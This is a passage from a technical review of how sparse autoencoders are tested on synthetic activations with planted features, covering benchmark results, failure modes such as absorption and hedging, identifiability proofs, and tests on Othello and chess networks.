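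The Matryoshka design's lead depends on L0. At an L0 of 20, the F1 of BatchTopK and JumpReLU rose to 0.82 while Matryoshka's fell to 0.86, and BatchTopK came slightly ahead on MCC (0.753 against 0.746). Chanin and Garriga-Alonso attribute Matryoshka's drop to latents that almost never fire at low L0. A higher L0 generally raised recall and lowered precision. Experimenters can tune L0 here because they know how many features are active, which nobody knows for a natural network.

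### Results with as many latents as features

Korznikov and colleagues tested TopK, BatchTopK, JumpReLU and Matryoshka SAEs on their smaller datasets, counting a feature as recovered at a cosine similarity above 0.8. When all features fired equally often, TopK recovered 99.9% of them. BatchTopK recovered 3 of the 3,200 features, and JumpReLU and Matryoshka recovered about as few, yet all three explained roughly 67% of the variance.

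Random directions can explain most of the variance in this setting. The best of 3,200 random directions has a chance-level cosine of about 0.35 with any given vector, which accounts for 12% of the vector's squared length. Subtracting that part, finding the best direction for the remainder and repeating this 20 times removes roughly 90% of the squared length, even though the directions are unrelated to the planted ones. An ordinary SAE chooses its latents in a single pass and can't search this well, but an explained variance of 67% is still no evidence that it has found the right features.

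An SAE can explain more than half of the variance while missing more than 90% of the features. With long-tailed feature frequencies, all four SAEs explained about 71% of the variance, but TopK recovered 43% of the features and the other three recovered 7–9%. Almost all the recovered features were among the most frequent. This is expected with a loss that weights every firing equally, because the most frequent 9% of features produce about 59% of all firings under this distribution.

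Korznikov and colleagues attribute TopK's success to its strict limit on the number of active latents per input, which leaves fewer alternative solutions for training to find. They ran the same four designs on SynthSAEBench, and TopK again came first. With k = 20, the average cosine between a planted feature and its nearest latent was 0.64 for TopK, 0.44 for JumpReLU, 0.32 for BatchTopK and 0.31 for Matryoshka.

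Matryoshka therefore came last on the benchmark where Chanin and Garriga-Alonso had found it best. The two teams used different training settings, and one averaged over planted features while the other averaged over latents or matched pairs. The SAEs of Korznikov and colleagues were probably also much wider, since TopK reached 0.83 with k = 100, and 4,096 latents seem too few to reach that score when they have to cover 16,384 features. Given these differences, neither ranking can be assumed to hold for the designs in general.

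### Why SAEs miss planted features

A shortage of latents partly explains the low scores on SynthSAEBench, but an SAE with fewer latents than features can still score perfectly. As a control, Chanin built an artificial SAE whose 4,096 latents have the exact directions and activations of the first 4,096 planted features, and it scores 1.0 on both MCC and F1. But training rewards reconstruction, and a narrow SAE can often reconstruct better by mixing several features in one latent than by representing one feature cleanly and ignoring the others. Three of the four designs still failed with 3,200 latents for 3,200 features, where there was no shortage.

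Rarity can't be the whole explanation either. It accounts well for which features the SAEs missed in the long-tailed dataset, but the same three designs did even worse when all features were equally common.

The encoder may also prevent recovery of the planted features. In *Toward Identifiable Sparse Autoencoders*, Nelson, Karaletsos and Locatello (2026) planted 4,096 directions in 768 dimensions, with strengths that could be positive or negative. They trained each design several times and measured how well the runs agreed, instead of comparing them with the planted features. Runs can agree without having recovered the planted directions, but if they disagree, at least one has failed to recover them.

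Matched latents from different TopK runs had an average cosine of only 0.61. TopK latents can't go below zero, so TopK needs two for every planted direction, one for each sign. Allowing negative values raised the average cosine to 0.94, but of the latents active in either run for a given input, only 49% were active in both.

Nelson and colleagues then kept those learned directions and replaced the encoder with a slower solver that picks latents step by step. The share of active latents in common rose from 49% to 91%, so the directions had been good enough and the encoder was often activating the wrong latents. Adding an encoder that revises its output over five steps and a penalty on overlapping latents raised the share to 99.7% and cut the reconstruction error from 0.318 to 0.001. The penalty made little difference by itself.

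This seems to conflict with the poor results of matching pursuit, which also picks latents step by step. The results probably differ because Nelson and colleagues gave the SAE a latent for every planted feature, so a more careful search could find the correct latents. On SynthSAEBench, three quarters of the features have no latent of their own, so a more careful search finds better ways to approximate them with the wrong latents. On activations from a real language model, the five-step encoder also improved reconstruction but reduced agreement between runs.

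### When only one answer fits the data

An SAE can also fail because the activations do not determine the features. *On the Limits of Sparse Autoencoders* (Cui, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) gives an example with three features in two dimensions. Feature 1 has the direction (1, 0), feature 2 has (0, 1) and feature 3 has (0, −1). If their strengths are 0.5, 1.0 and 0.8, the activation is (0.5, 0.2). An SAE with exactly the right directions will output strengths of 0.5, 0.2 and 0, so feature 1 will look like the strongest when it is the weakest.

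No encoder could do better on that input, because strengths of 0.5, 0.2 and 0 produce the same activation with fewer features. Cui and colleagues prove that the problem is general in a simplified SAE without offsets or a sparsity penalty. If overlapping features form opposite pairs or regular polygons, the planted directions minimise the loss, but the recovered strengths can be too small or zero when those features are active together. They prove full recovery only in the limit of extreme sparsity, where an input almost never has more than one active feature.

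*Complete or Sparse* (Zhou and Klindt, 2026) gives a more general condition. Suppose the directions are known and at most k features are active at once. The activation determines the strengths uniquely if no combination of 2k or fewer directions, with weights that aren't all zero, adds up to zero. If two different sets of strengths gave the same activation, subtracting one from the other would give such a combination.

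Random directions in D dimensions meet this condition for any k up to D/2. D/2 is 50 for the datasets of Korznikov and colleagues and 384 for SynthSAEBench, well above their averages of 20 and 34 active features. Someone who knew the directions and had unlimited time to search could therefore find the exact feature strengths for nearly every input. An SAE also has to learn the directions, and it must find the strengths with a quick encoder.

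*Taming Polysemanticity in LLMs* covers the harder case where the directions are unknown. It contains a proof that the data determine the planted directions almost exactly, up to their order and scale, under these conditions:

- Each input has only a few active features, and this number stays fixed as the total number of features grows.
- Each feature is reasonably strong on average when it is active.
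- No feature accompanies another too often. For any two features i and j, the share of i's firings on which j is also active must be far below 1/√N, where N is the number of features.
- The directions are nearly perpendicular.

Even then, an alternative solution may split a planted feature into several finer ones. In an experiment with 256 features in 48 dimensions, recovery fell sharply as co-occurrence approached the limit of 1/√256, or about 6%.

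For the 16,384 features of SynthSAEBench, the co-occurrence limit is 0.8%. The proof offers no guarantee there, because a child feature never fires without its parent, which makes the co-occurrence 100% for thousands of pairs. In the equal-frequency dataset of Korznikov and colleagues, a given feature accompanies another on about 0.6% of its firings, which is below that dataset's limit of 1.8%. Regardless of the proof, TopK's 99.9% shows that the activations in that dataset contained enough information to find the planted directions. The other three designs failed on the same data because of how they work or how they were trained.

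Nelson and colleagues give conditions under which two SAEs must learn nearly the same directions and activations. Reconstruction must be accurate, and latents that occur together must be nearly perpendicular. The combinations of latents must also be varied enough. For example, for every latent, there must be pairs of inputs that share that latent and no other. Planted feature trees break this rule because two inputs that share "dog" always share "animal" too.

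Overlap between features that never fire together does no direct harm. Costa and Tolooshams (2026), in *Interference Beyond Geometry in Concept Extraction*, measure the interference between two latents as

(cosine between their directions) × (how often both fire) × (average product of their strengths when they do).

Average overlap between feature directions is an incomplete measure of how hard a synthetic test is, because interference also depends on which features occur together. The directions for "dog" and "bird" can overlap considerably without interfering if the two features never occur together, while a parent and child with a modest overlap interfere every time the child is active, because the parent is active too.

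Costa and Tolooshams also show that training pushes the directions of latents that fire together towards right angles if the encoder and decoder share unit-length directions and there are no offsets. Such an SAE would tend to distort two planted features whose directions overlap and that often occur together. Most SAEs in use have separate encoders and offsets, which weaken this effect.

### The geometry each design assumes

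All of these tests plant features that are single directions and add together. *Projecting Assumptions* (Hindupur, Lubana et al., 2025) argues that each SAE design works well only for concepts arranged in a particular way, so changing the arrangement changes which concepts the SAE finds. A latent in a standard or JumpReLU SAE fires on everything on one side of a flat boundary, so it suits a concept that such a boundary can separate from all the others. TopK latents compete, which allows more flexible boundaries based on angle, but every input gets the same number of latents however complex its concept is.

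The test used clusters of points, each representing one concept. In two dimensions, a straight line could separate some clusters far from the origin from the rest, but not others closer in. Standard and JumpReLU SAEs had latents with a perfect F1 score for a separable cluster, but their scores never exceeded about 0.5 for an inseparable one. TopK SAEs had middling scores on both kinds.

In a second experiment, five clusters in 128 dimensions varied along 6, 14, 30, 62 and 126 dimensions. TopK explained 80% of the variance within a cluster only when k exceeded the number of dimensions along which it varied. The other designs adjusted the number of active latents to the cluster.

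Hindupur and colleagues also designed an SAE called SpaDE, which responds to the distance between an activation and learned reference points and can vary how many latents are active. It had a perfect F1 on both kinds of cluster in the two-dimensional test. Since they designed SpaDE around the properties they tested, this result supports their explanation of the other failures more than it shows that SpaDE is a better general tool. Each point in their test belongs to only one cluster, whereas dozens of features are active at once in SynthSAEBench.

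The same idea helps explain TopK's uneven results. In the equal-frequency dataset, every input has about 20 active features, each with a single direction and a positive strength, which is nearly the case TopK was designed for. TopK did worse when frequencies varied widely, and even worse in the tests with negative strengths. A high recovery score on synthetic data may mainly show that the experimenter's generating equation suits the SAE.

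Real networks may not follow the generating equation. Zhou and Klindt prove that when a classifier's layer has fewer dimensions than the number of independent variables its task depends on, the best representation is generally nonlinear. In their experiment, the task depended on eight such variables. A nonlinear encoder beat a linear one when the layer had fewer than eight dimensions, and both came close to a perfect fit when it had eight or more. For this reason, Chanin and Garriga-Alonso treat their benchmark as a minimum requirement. An SAE that fails when features really are directions is unlikely to work on a language model, but one that succeeds may still fail there. They also acknowledge that nobody knows how many features to use or how much those features should correlate or overlap.

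### Directions without meanings

In the data, "dog" and "animal" are illustrative names for two random vectors, and the "dog" vector never appears without the "animal" vector. Since the vectors have no meaning for a labeller to describe, these experiments test only the extraction step.

These results still give some idea of how good the labels could be. Suppose a latent has a precision and recall of 0.73, which gives the average F1 for BatchTopK at an L0 of 25. If its feature had a meaning, 27% of the excerpts on which the latent fired would not contain the feature, and the latent would fail to fire on 27% of the excerpts that did contain it. The explainer would have to write a label from this evidence, and even a label that correctly named the feature would often mispredict whether the latent fires.

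## How mixed and split features lead to wrong labels

SAEs miss planted features in a few recurring ways, and each leads to a different kind of wrong label. Researchers found most of these errors in toy models with two to fifty planted features. The experiments used no labeller, so the labels given here are what one would probably write, based on when each latent fires.

### Composed features

An SAE composes features when it learns a latent for "red square" even though the experimenter planted "red" and "square" separately. *Tree SAE* (2026) explains that the composed latent can reconstruct just as well with fewer active latents.

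A toy experiment from 2024 had essentially the following structure. Every input has one colour, red or blue, and one shape, square or circle. A small network compresses the four features into two dimensions and stores opposites in opposite directions. Red is (1, 0), blue is (−1, 0), square is (0, 1) and circle is (0, −1). A red square with both features at strength 1 gives the activation (1, 1). Separate latents for "red" and "square" would each fire at 1, for a total of 2. A single latent with the diagonal direction (0.71, 0.71) rebuilds the same activation at a strength of 1.41, so it has a lower sparsity penalty. Four diagonal latents cover all four combinations of colour and shape.

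In the first version of the experiment, the colour and the shape always had equal strengths, and only one of five SAEs found any planted feature. When the experimenters instead drew the two strengths independently between 0 and 1, the SAEs learned the diagonals even more cleanly.

Rebuilding every red square now requires two diagonal latents instead of one. If red has strength 0.9 and square 0.3, the activation is (0.9, 0.3), which equals the "red square" latent at 0.85 plus the "red circle" latent at 0.42. Averaged over all strengths, the diagonal latents add up to 0.94 per input and the planted ones to 1.00, so the penalty is still lower for the diagonals.

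The "red circle" latent therefore fires on a red square whenever red is stronger than square, and on a blue circle whenever circle is stronger than blue. If the four combinations are equally common, only half of its firings are on red circles. But its strongest firings are all on red circles, so a labeller would call it "red circle". That label would have a precision of 0.5 and a recall of 1, and no latent would get the label "red".

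One commenter argued that the SAEs had succeeded. An SAE receives only points in a plane, and the same plane has infinitely many pairs of axes, so it would be impossible to tell from the data which pair the experimenter intended. Another commenter pointed out that when the strengths are equal, every point lies on a diagonal, which makes the diagonals the natural directions. The experimenters conceded that the true features of their first dataset were not the ones they had intended. They still leaned towards calling the second result a failure, because researchers use SAEs to look for the features underlying natural language, but they accepted that an SAE might be unable to learn the original axes.

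The objection seems right about the first dataset but wrong about the second. In the second, the strengths are independent, so the points fill a square whose sides are parallel to the planted directions, and the data therefore contain information about those directions. A method that looked for statistically independent components could use that information, but the SAE's loss is still lower for the diagonals.

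SAEs can miss the planted directions for reasons other than the loss. When 75% of inputs had only a colour or only a shape, the planted directions would have had the lower average penalty (about 0.63 against 0.77), but the SAEs still didn't find them reliably.

When the planted features are known, researchers can recognize a composed latent by its cosine of about 0.71 with each of two features. Without known features, they can train a second SAE on the decoder directions of the first. *A is for Absorption* (Chanin, Wilken-Smith and colleagues, 2024) mentions a case in which this method split an "Einstein" latent into parts such as "German", "physicist" and "starts with E".

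### Split features

Splitting is the reverse of mixing, because several latents each cover part of one planted feature. In an SAE for Gemma-2-2B, a small language model from Google, Chanin and colleagues found one latent that fires on words starting with a lowercase "l" and another that fires on words starting with a capital "L". If the answer key has only "starts with L" and the two cases are equally common, each latent has a precision of 1, a recall of 0.5 and an F1 of 0.67.

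Splitting "starts with L" into an uppercase latent and a lowercase latent does little harm as long as the labels mention case. If a labeller writes "starts with L" for both latents, each label will be wrong about half the words it covers. To detect splitting, Chanin and colleagues train a classifier on the best latent, then on the best two, and so on. For "L", the second latent raised F1 by about 0.08, while further latents added less than 0.01 each.

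### Absorption

Absorption can happen when one feature never fires without another, as "dog" never fires without "animal". Chanin and colleagues planted four perpendicular features in 50 dimensions and trained an SAE with four latents. When the features fired independently, the SAE recovered all four. When feature 1 could fire only together with feature 0, the latent for feature 0 stopped firing whenever feature 1 was active, and the latent for feature 1 output the directions of both features.

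They also proved that this lowers the loss. Let a and d be perpendicular directions of length one for "animal" and "dog", and let δ be the degree of absorption, from 0 to 1:

| | Encoder direction | Decoder direction |
|---|---|---|
| "Animal" latent | a − δd | a |
| "Dog" latent | d | d + δa |

A cat produces the activation a. The "animal" latent fires at 1, the "dog" latent stays at 0, and the output is a. A dog produces a + d. The "animal" latent fires at 1 − δ and the "dog" latent at 1, so the output is (1 − δ)a + d + δa = a + d. The reconstruction is perfect for every δ, but the latents add up to 2 − δ on a dog, so the penalty is lowest at δ = 1.

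This version of the proof lets the second decoder direction grow longer as δ rises, which most SAEs don't allow. Fixing its length at one raises the total on a dog at full absorption from 1 to 1.41, still well below 2.

If dogs make up 40% of animal inputs, full absorption cuts the average number of active latents per animal input from 1.4 to 1. The "animal" latent then fires on every animal except dogs, so as a detector of animals it has a precision of 1, a recall of 0.6 and an F1 of 2 × 0.6 / 1.6 = 0.75. It still matches perfectly by direction, with a cosine of 1, but not by activity, while the "dog" latent matches perfectly by activity but has a cosine of only 0.71.

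The label "dog" is also misleading because deleting that latent removes the information that the input is an animal at all. Neither the label's precision nor its recall would show this.

Chanin and colleagues found the same pattern in Gemma-2-2B using the first letters of words, which are easy to check. One latent seemed to detect words starting with "S", with an F1 of 0.81, but it didn't fire on "short", and a latent for the word "short" fired instead. The second latent's direction had a cosine of 0.12 with the "starts with S" direction, about a fifth of the first latent's, but it fired about five times as strongly, so it contributed a similar amount of the "S" direction. Deleting it badly hurt the model's ability to name the first letter of "short". After they removed the "S" component from its direction, deleting it had no significant effect.

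Absorption can be partial. When the parent's strength varied in the toy model, its latent fired at 0.22 instead of 1 on a typical input with both features, and did not fire if the parent was somewhat weaker than usual. A child that fired without its parent 5% of the time still weakened the parent's latent, from 1.00 to 0.67. BatchTopK SAEs have no sparsity penalty, but they also absorbed features, because needing fewer latents for one feature leaves more for the others.

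A mismatch between a latent's encoder and decoder directions is a sign of absorption. In the toy model, these directions have a cosine of 0.71 for each affected latent at full absorption, compared with 1 for a clean latent. Chanin and colleagues caution that a mismatch may have other causes.

Some researchers use the word for a different error, in which one parent latent replaces several child latents. Zhang, Yuan and colleagues (2026), in *HiPACE*, work out when this pays. Let each fruit have the direction v + αrᵢ, where v is shared, rᵢ is specific to that fruit, and all of these directions are perpendicular and of length one. If k fruits are active and each active latent costs λ, child latents rebuild the input exactly at a cost of λk. A single "fruit" latent costs λ and leaves an error of α²k. It is cheaper when

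λ > α²k / (k − 1).

With α = 0.5, the threshold is 0.5 for two active fruits and 0.31 for five. With only one active fruit, the parent latent never wins. In trained TopK SAEs, the switch came within one step of the predicted number of active latents in 12 of 16 settings.

The label "fruit" would be accurate here, but apples, bananas and pears would have no latents of their own. A recovery score with a threshold of 0.8 would still count all three as found, because at α = 0.5 the "fruit" direction has a cosine similarity of 0.89 with each of their directions.

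### Hedging

Absorption requires a latent for each feature. If the SAE has only one latent for the two, it mixes them. *Feature Hedging* (Chanin, Dulka and Garriga-Alonso, 2025) calls this hedging. In one of its examples, a parent feature fires alone on 30% of inputs and with its child on another 10%. We can again call them "animal" and "dog", with perpendicular directions and strengths of 1.

The best direction for the single latent depends on how often the features fire and how often they do so together. The second-moment matrix M records this. Each entry is the average product of two strengths:

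| | Animal | Dog |
|---|---|---|
| Animal | 0.4 | 0.1 |
| Dog | 0.1 | 0.1 |

A latent with direction u, used for both the encoder and the decoder, rebuilds an activation x as (u·x)u. The average squared error is 0.5 − uᵀMu, where 0.5 = 0.4 + 0.1 is the average of ‖x‖², so the error is smallest when u is the eigenvector of M with the largest eigenvalue. The eigenvalues solve μ² − 0.5μ + 0.03 = 0, which gives 0.43 and 0.07. For 0.43, the first row of M gives 0.4u₁ + 0.1u₂ = 0.43u₁, so u₂ is about 0.3u₁. Scaled to length one, the direction is (0.96, 0.29).

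The best latent has a cosine of 0.96 with "animal" and 0.29 with "dog". Its error is 0.07, compared with 0.10 for a pure "animal" latent. A sparsity penalty does little to prevent this mixture, because the mixed latent fires on the same inputs as the pure one and its average activation is only slightly higher, at 0.41 instead of 0.40. Swapping the two frequencies, so that most animals are dogs, changes the cosines to 0.76 and 0.65.

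This latent fires on all animals and nothing else, but it fires at 1.25 on dogs and 0.96 on other animals, so all its strongest examples are dogs. A labeller shown only those examples would call it "dog", a label with a precision of 0.25 and an F1 of 0.4.

Chanin and colleagues also found hedging in one-latent SAEs trained on features that were correlated but not hierarchical. When the correlation was positive, the latent picked up some of the second feature, though a strong sparsity penalty could prevent this. When the correlation was negative, the latent picked up a negative component of the second feature, and no penalty prevented this, because the negative component doesn't make the latent fire more often. When the features were independent, the latent picked up none of the second feature, and the decoder's offset absorbed that feature's average.

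Because hedging affects the encoder and decoder alike, comparing the two won't reveal it. Chanin and colleagues tested for it by adding 64 latents to a trained SAE and training it further. If the old latents had mixed in features that the new latents came to represent, their directions should shift more along the new latents' directions than along random ones. On Gemma-2-2B, this shift was largest for SAEs with 4,096 latents or fewer but was still present at 65,536. In one case, the old latent that shifted most along a new latent for web page stylesheets was one for "rel", the HTML attribute that web pages mainly use to link to stylesheets.

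Width therefore has opposite effects on the two errors. Widening an SAE reduces hedging but gives children their own latents, which makes absorption possible.

### Too few active latents

An SAE can have a latent for every feature and still mix them if too few latents may fire at once. Suppose that a third of inputs contain only A, a third only B, and a third both, and that only one latent may fire on each input. An SAE with the true directions leaves out one feature whenever both are present, so its average squared error is 0.33. Replacing the direction for A with (0.85, 0.53), the best single direction for the inputs that contain A (found as before), lowers the average error to 0.13, so the SAE reconstructs inputs better with the wrong direction.

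Chanin and Garriga-Alonso (2025), in *Sparse but Wrong*, tested this with 50 perpendicular features in 100 dimensions, an SAE with 50 latents, and random correlations between features. On average 11 features were active, and at an L0 of 11 the SAE learned every feature correctly. At an L0 of 5, every latent mixed its own feature with positive components of features that tended to fire with it and negative components of features that tended not to. At an L0 of 18, the SAE also mixed features, but many latents were still correct.

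An SAE built with exactly the right directions and limited to an L0 of 5 had a squared error of 4.88, while the trained SAE's was 2.73. At an L0 of 1 or 2, the trained SAEs explained more than twice as much variance as the correct one, though their latents barely resembled the planted features.

Researchers usually compare SAE designs by plotting reconstruction quality at each L0 and treating the design with the higher curve as better. This comparison is misleading below the true L0, where a perfect SAE would score lower than one that mixes features.

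Setting the L0 slightly wrong is enough to mix features. In a smaller test with five features and a true L0 of 2, Chanin and Garriga-Alonso started an SAE at the correct solution and trained it at an L0 of 1.8. Four of the features were correlated only with the fifth, and each of their latents picked up a component of it with the same sign as the correlation. In a language model, a "French poetry" latent might likewise pick up a negative component of "Harry Potter", because the two rarely appear together. A labeller would still write "French poetry", but the latent would fire too weakly, or not at all, on a French poem about Harry Potter.

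A wrong L0 can be detected from the decoder. If the latents are clean, most of their decoder directions should be nearly perpendicular to any given activation, because most features are absent from it. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso project each activation onto every decoder direction, rank the projections from largest to smallest, and take one well down the ranking, about halfway in a large SAE. Mixed latents make this value larger. In the 50-feature model, it was smallest at the true L0 of 11, as was the average overlap between decoder directions.

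For layer 12 of Gemma-2-2B, the same measure was smallest at an L0 of about 200 to 250 in BatchTopK SAEs with 32,768 latents. SAEs in that range also did best on a separate task, where a classifier had to detect known concepts using only 16 latents. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso checked a collection of published SAEs and found that most have an L0 below 100. Nobody knows the true L0 of Gemma-2-2B, so the evidence is the agreement between two indirect measures. It is less clear in layer 5, where the curve had a long, nearly flat stretch instead of a sharp minimum. At an L0 of 750 in layer 12, some latents looked cleaner than at 200 and others more mixed, which suggests that no single L0 suits them all.

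### A larger test without these errors

SAEs fail less cleanly when more features overlap. *A Dominant Diffuse Phase in the Sparse Autoencoder Phase Diagram* reports on SAEs trained on 256 planted features in 64 dimensions, with up to 128 parent-child pairs. Theory predicts that the best solution for a single pair merges its two features. In 200 training runs, no SAE recovered all the features, and none had a latent that cleanly blended two.

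Most latents had only a moderate cosine with any planted feature, and far too many fired on each input. In the setting with the best median cosine, about 115 of 256 latents were active on each input, although only about 6 planted features were. Reconstruction was still nearly perfect. Making half the pairs hierarchical hardly changed the results. Doubling the training time didn't help, and neither did another 3,300 runs with a more common training method across all the planned settings.

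These SAEs used a standard sparsity penalty, and newer designs might do better. Still, the result gives reason to doubt that every bad latent comes from absorption or hedging. A latent that fires on nearly half of all inputs and follows no planted feature closely has no correct short label.

### What the strongest examples hide

A labeller shown only the strongest examples cannot detect absorption. The examples for the "animal" latent would show cats, horses and birds, but would not indicate that the latent does not activate on dogs. For the same reason, the labeller cannot detect weakening by a negatively correlated feature.

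Random excerpts on which the latent is inactive seldom reveal the gap, just as they seldom reveal the wrong year in the label "years 2000 and 2001". If 5% of excerpts are about animals and 40% of those are about dogs, a scorer given five inactive excerpts has about a 10% chance of seeing one about dogs. Harder negatives would help in the toy model, where the "animal" and "dog" decoder directions are similar. They might not have helped with "short", whose direction had little similarity to that of the "S" latent.

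In cases of composition, positive hedging and low L0, the strongest examples show the combination of features but leave out the weaker firings on inputs with only one of them. Labels written from the full range of activation strengths should have fewer of these errors. The labeller still needs a way to describe a latent that fires on all animals but most strongly on dogs, because "animal" alone would omit the stronger response to dogs.

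### Remedies tested on planted features

The 2024 experiments on composed features tested two versions of a penalty on overlap between decoder directions, and neither helped. This makes sense for the toy model, since the four diagonals are exactly as far apart as the four planted directions.

Hedging between correlated features disappeared when Chanin and colleagues gave their two-feature model a second latent. Providing a latent for every feature isn't practical in a language model, which probably has too many features.

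The nested groups of a Matryoshka SAE reduce absorption. If the "animal" latent is in a small group without a "dog" latent, that group will reconstruct dogs poorly unless "animal" fires on them. But a small group is in effect a narrow SAE, so it causes hedging, which adds some of the child feature ("dog") to the encoder of the parent latent ("animal"). Since absorption subtracts some of the child feature from the same encoder, Chanin and colleagues gave the small group's loss an adjustable weight in *Feature Hedging* so that the two errors would cancel.

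They tested this on a parent with three equally common children. They started the SAE at the correct solution, and with a weight of 0.25 it stayed nearly perfect. When the children fired on 2%, 20% and 50% of the parent's inputs, no single weight worked for all three. The best compromise, 0.17, left some hedging of the most common child and some absorption of the rarest.

On Gemma-2-2B, reducing the weight by a quarter for each smaller group improved several benchmark scores over both ordinary and standard Matryoshka SAEs. One of these benchmarks, targeted probe perturbation, checks whether deleting the latents for one concept leaves others intact. Chanin's later audit found that its scores can fall as an SAE trains for longer, so the improvement on this benchmark is weak evidence.

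An L0 that starts too high is easier to correct than one that starts too low. In the 50-feature model, Chanin and Garriga-Alonso lowered the L0 from 20 to the true value of 11 during training, and the SAE learned the correct features. When they raised it from 2 to 11, many latents stayed wrong. JumpReLU SAEs settled near the true L0 over a wide range of sparsity penalties. An automatic search can also start with a high L0 and lower it until the decoder projections stop shrinking. This worked well on planted features but needed a lot of manual tuning on language models.

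## Training networks on data whose hidden variables are known

A labeller needs meaningful features, and the planted directions in synthetic activations have no meaning. Experimenters can get meaningful features by choosing variables, such as the positions of chess pieces, and generating data that depend on them. They train an ordinary network on the data without giving it the variables, then train an SAE on the network's activations and compare the SAE's latents with the variables.

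The experimenter knows which variables shaped the data, but training determines which of them the network represents. A network trained to name the shapes in coloured pictures can discard the colours after its early layers, so the absence of a "red" latent in an SAE on a later layer may be correct. Before counting a missing label as an error, the experimenter has to show that the network represents the variable at that layer.

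### Checking that the network represents a variable

The usual check is to train a small model, called a probe, to predict the variable from activations, as in the example of the merged digits. A linear probe uses only a weighted sum of the activation's entries.

A probe can score well using only information that is already in the network's input. In the board game Othello, players place discs and flip the opponent's discs that they trap. Every square in the list of moves so far holds a disc, so a probe can tell empty squares from occupied ones even if the network has learned nothing about the game, but identifying a disc's colour requires tracking the flips.

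Garg (2026), in *How High Is 0.6?*, proposes comparing each probe score with a floor, which is what simple inputs already predict, and a ceiling, which is what the full input can predict:

share recovered = (probe score − floor) / (ceiling − floor)

Garg tested this on networks that combine the results of several studies. The true effects vary between studies by a hidden amount, which the network has to infer. The probe predicted a quantity that depends on this amount, and its score was R², the share of variance explained. On new data dominated by sampling error, R² fell from 0.64 to 0.40 because the data were less informative, not because the network represented the quantity less well. The ceiling fell from 0.82 to 0.47 and the floor rose from 0.01 to 0.09, so the probe recovered 78% of the range between them on the original data and 82% on the new data.

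Experimenters test whether the network also uses the variable by changing the activation along the probe's direction and checking whether the output changes as if the variable had changed. *From States to Dynamics* (Cao, Hindupur and Ba, 2026) cites several studies that did this for Othello, where editing a network's internal representation of the board changes the moves it predicts.

If both checks succeed and the SAE has no latent for the variable, the SAE has missed something that the network uses.

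The result can also depend on how long the network trained. According to *Grammar Sparsity Sets How Transformers Learn Random Languages* (2026), transformers (the type of network behind most language models) learned some artificial grammars one level at a time, with a plateau between levels, and others in a single step. If an experimenter stopped training during a plateau, the answer key would include variables that the network had not yet learned.

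### Chess and Othello

Board games suit this method because a list of moves determines the board without showing it. *Measuring Progress in Dictionary Learning for Language Model Interpretability* (Karvonen, Wright and colleagues, 2024) used them to test SAEs. Its Othello network, OthelloGPT, came from Li and colleagues and was trained on 20 million games of random legal moves. A chess network of the same design was trained on 16 million human games and predicted a legal move 99.8% of the time.

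The answer key is a list of yes-or-no properties of the board, such as "there is a knight on F3". Chess has 768 of these (12 kinds of piece on 64 squares) and Othello has 128 (two colours on 64 squares). Karvonen and colleagues trained more than 500 SAEs for each game and scored them in two ways. Coverage, described earlier, averages the F1 of the best single latent for each property. Board reconstruction lets latents work together:

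1. In 1,000 games, find every property that holds at least 95% of the time when a given latent fires.
2. In another 1,000 games, predict each of those properties whenever the latent fires.
3. Compute the F1 of the predicted board.

The best scores were:

| | Chess coverage | Chess reconstruction | Othello coverage | Othello reconstruction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SAE on a network with random weights | 0.11 | 0.01 | 0.27 | 0.08 |
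| SAE on the trained network | 0.48 | 0.85 | 0.52 | 0.95 |
| Linear probes on the trained network | 0.98 | 0.98 | 0.99 | 0.99 |

The random network received the same moves, so the SAEs' higher scores on the trained network come from what it learned. The auto-interpretability scores that Heap and colleagues studied did not distinguish trained networks from random ones in this way. The probes could recover almost the whole board, so the remaining gap is a shortcoming of the SAEs.

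Reconstruction is much higher than coverage because it doesn't require one latent per property. Suppose a latent fires only when there is a knight on F3 and a pawn on E4. It has perfect precision for each piece but low recall, because either piece is often there without the other. Several such latents can together locate the knight even if none of them detects it well alone. A coverage of 0.48 therefore means that many latents would need more complicated labels than the ones in the answer key, not that half the board is missing.

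The Othello coverage score is less impressive than it looks, because a latent that always fired would have an average F1 of roughly 0.4. Averaged over a game, a square holds a disc of a given colour about 27% of the time. In chess, where most properties are rare, the same latent would score below 0.1. Always firing doesn't inflate the reconstruction score, because a latent that does so can't reach 95% precision for such properties.

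Karvonen and colleagues also found that SAEs with 4,096 and 8,192 latents looked equally good on the usual comparison of sparsity with how well the network predicted moves from the reconstructed activations. However, the wider SAEs did better on both board scores.

An answer key can also describe the hidden variables in different terms from those the network uses. OthelloGPT mainly represents discs as "mine" or "theirs", relative to the player about to move, instead of as black or white. Let x be 1 if a disc belongs to that player and −1 if it doesn't, and let t be 1 on Black's turn and −1 on White's. The disc is black when xt = 1. If the four combinations of x and t are equally common, xt has zero correlation with any weighted sum of x and t. A latent that detects "my disc" perfectly would then identify black discs correctly only half the time. Karvonen and colleagues avoided this problem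 by using only activations from just before White's moves, when "mine" always means white.

### What OthelloGPT knows about the game

A network could store a second copy of the board, and an SAE might find either copy. *Automatically Finding Rule-Based Neurons in OthelloGPT* (2025) tests for a second copy by deleting the directions that a linear probe uses to classify squares as empty, mine or theirs. The original probe was 99.4% accurate. After the deletion, a new probe trained on the same games reached only 33%, which is chance for three classes. This rules out a second copy that a linear probe could read in the layer tested, but not one stored in a more complicated form.

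A network may not treat the board as a single state, even if researchers can read the board from it. Cao and colleagues describe work by Vafa and colleagues on a version of OthelloGPT trained on championship games. Two openings can lead to the same board, but this version sometimes predicted a move after one opening and rejected it after the other. It also produced mostly invalid games when the researchers replaced a small fraction of its moves with other legal ones. The version trained on random games did not have these problems. A label such as "my disc on D3" could predict a latent's firing equally well in both versions, but it would overstate the championship version's understanding of the game.

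Cao and colleagues extended this kind of test from a game's positions to its rules. They replaced single moves in games with illegal ones and measured the distance between the activations for successive moves. After an illegal move, these distances tended to be shorter than usual. A score based on this pattern ranked a random illegal move above a random legal one 68% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. Using distances between latent activations in the best of eight SAE designs raised this to about 75%. This second score combines all 8,192 latents, so it doesn't identify a latent for "illegal move". Cao and colleagues also don't claim that the pattern affects the network's predictions.

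To be fair, the comparison of the eight designs used SAEs with similar sparsity (L0), with between 184 and 260 latents active at a time. Board reconstruction still ranged from 0.46 to 0.94, so SAEs with similar L0 can differ widely in how much of the board they recover.

### Artificial languages

Grammars provide hidden variables that are closer to those of ordinary text. Menon, Krueger and colleagues (2024), in *Analyzing (In)Abilities of SAEs via Formal Languages*, trained small transformers on three artificial languages:

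- **Dyck-2** consists of correctly matched brackets of two types. Its main hidden variable is depth, the number of brackets still open.
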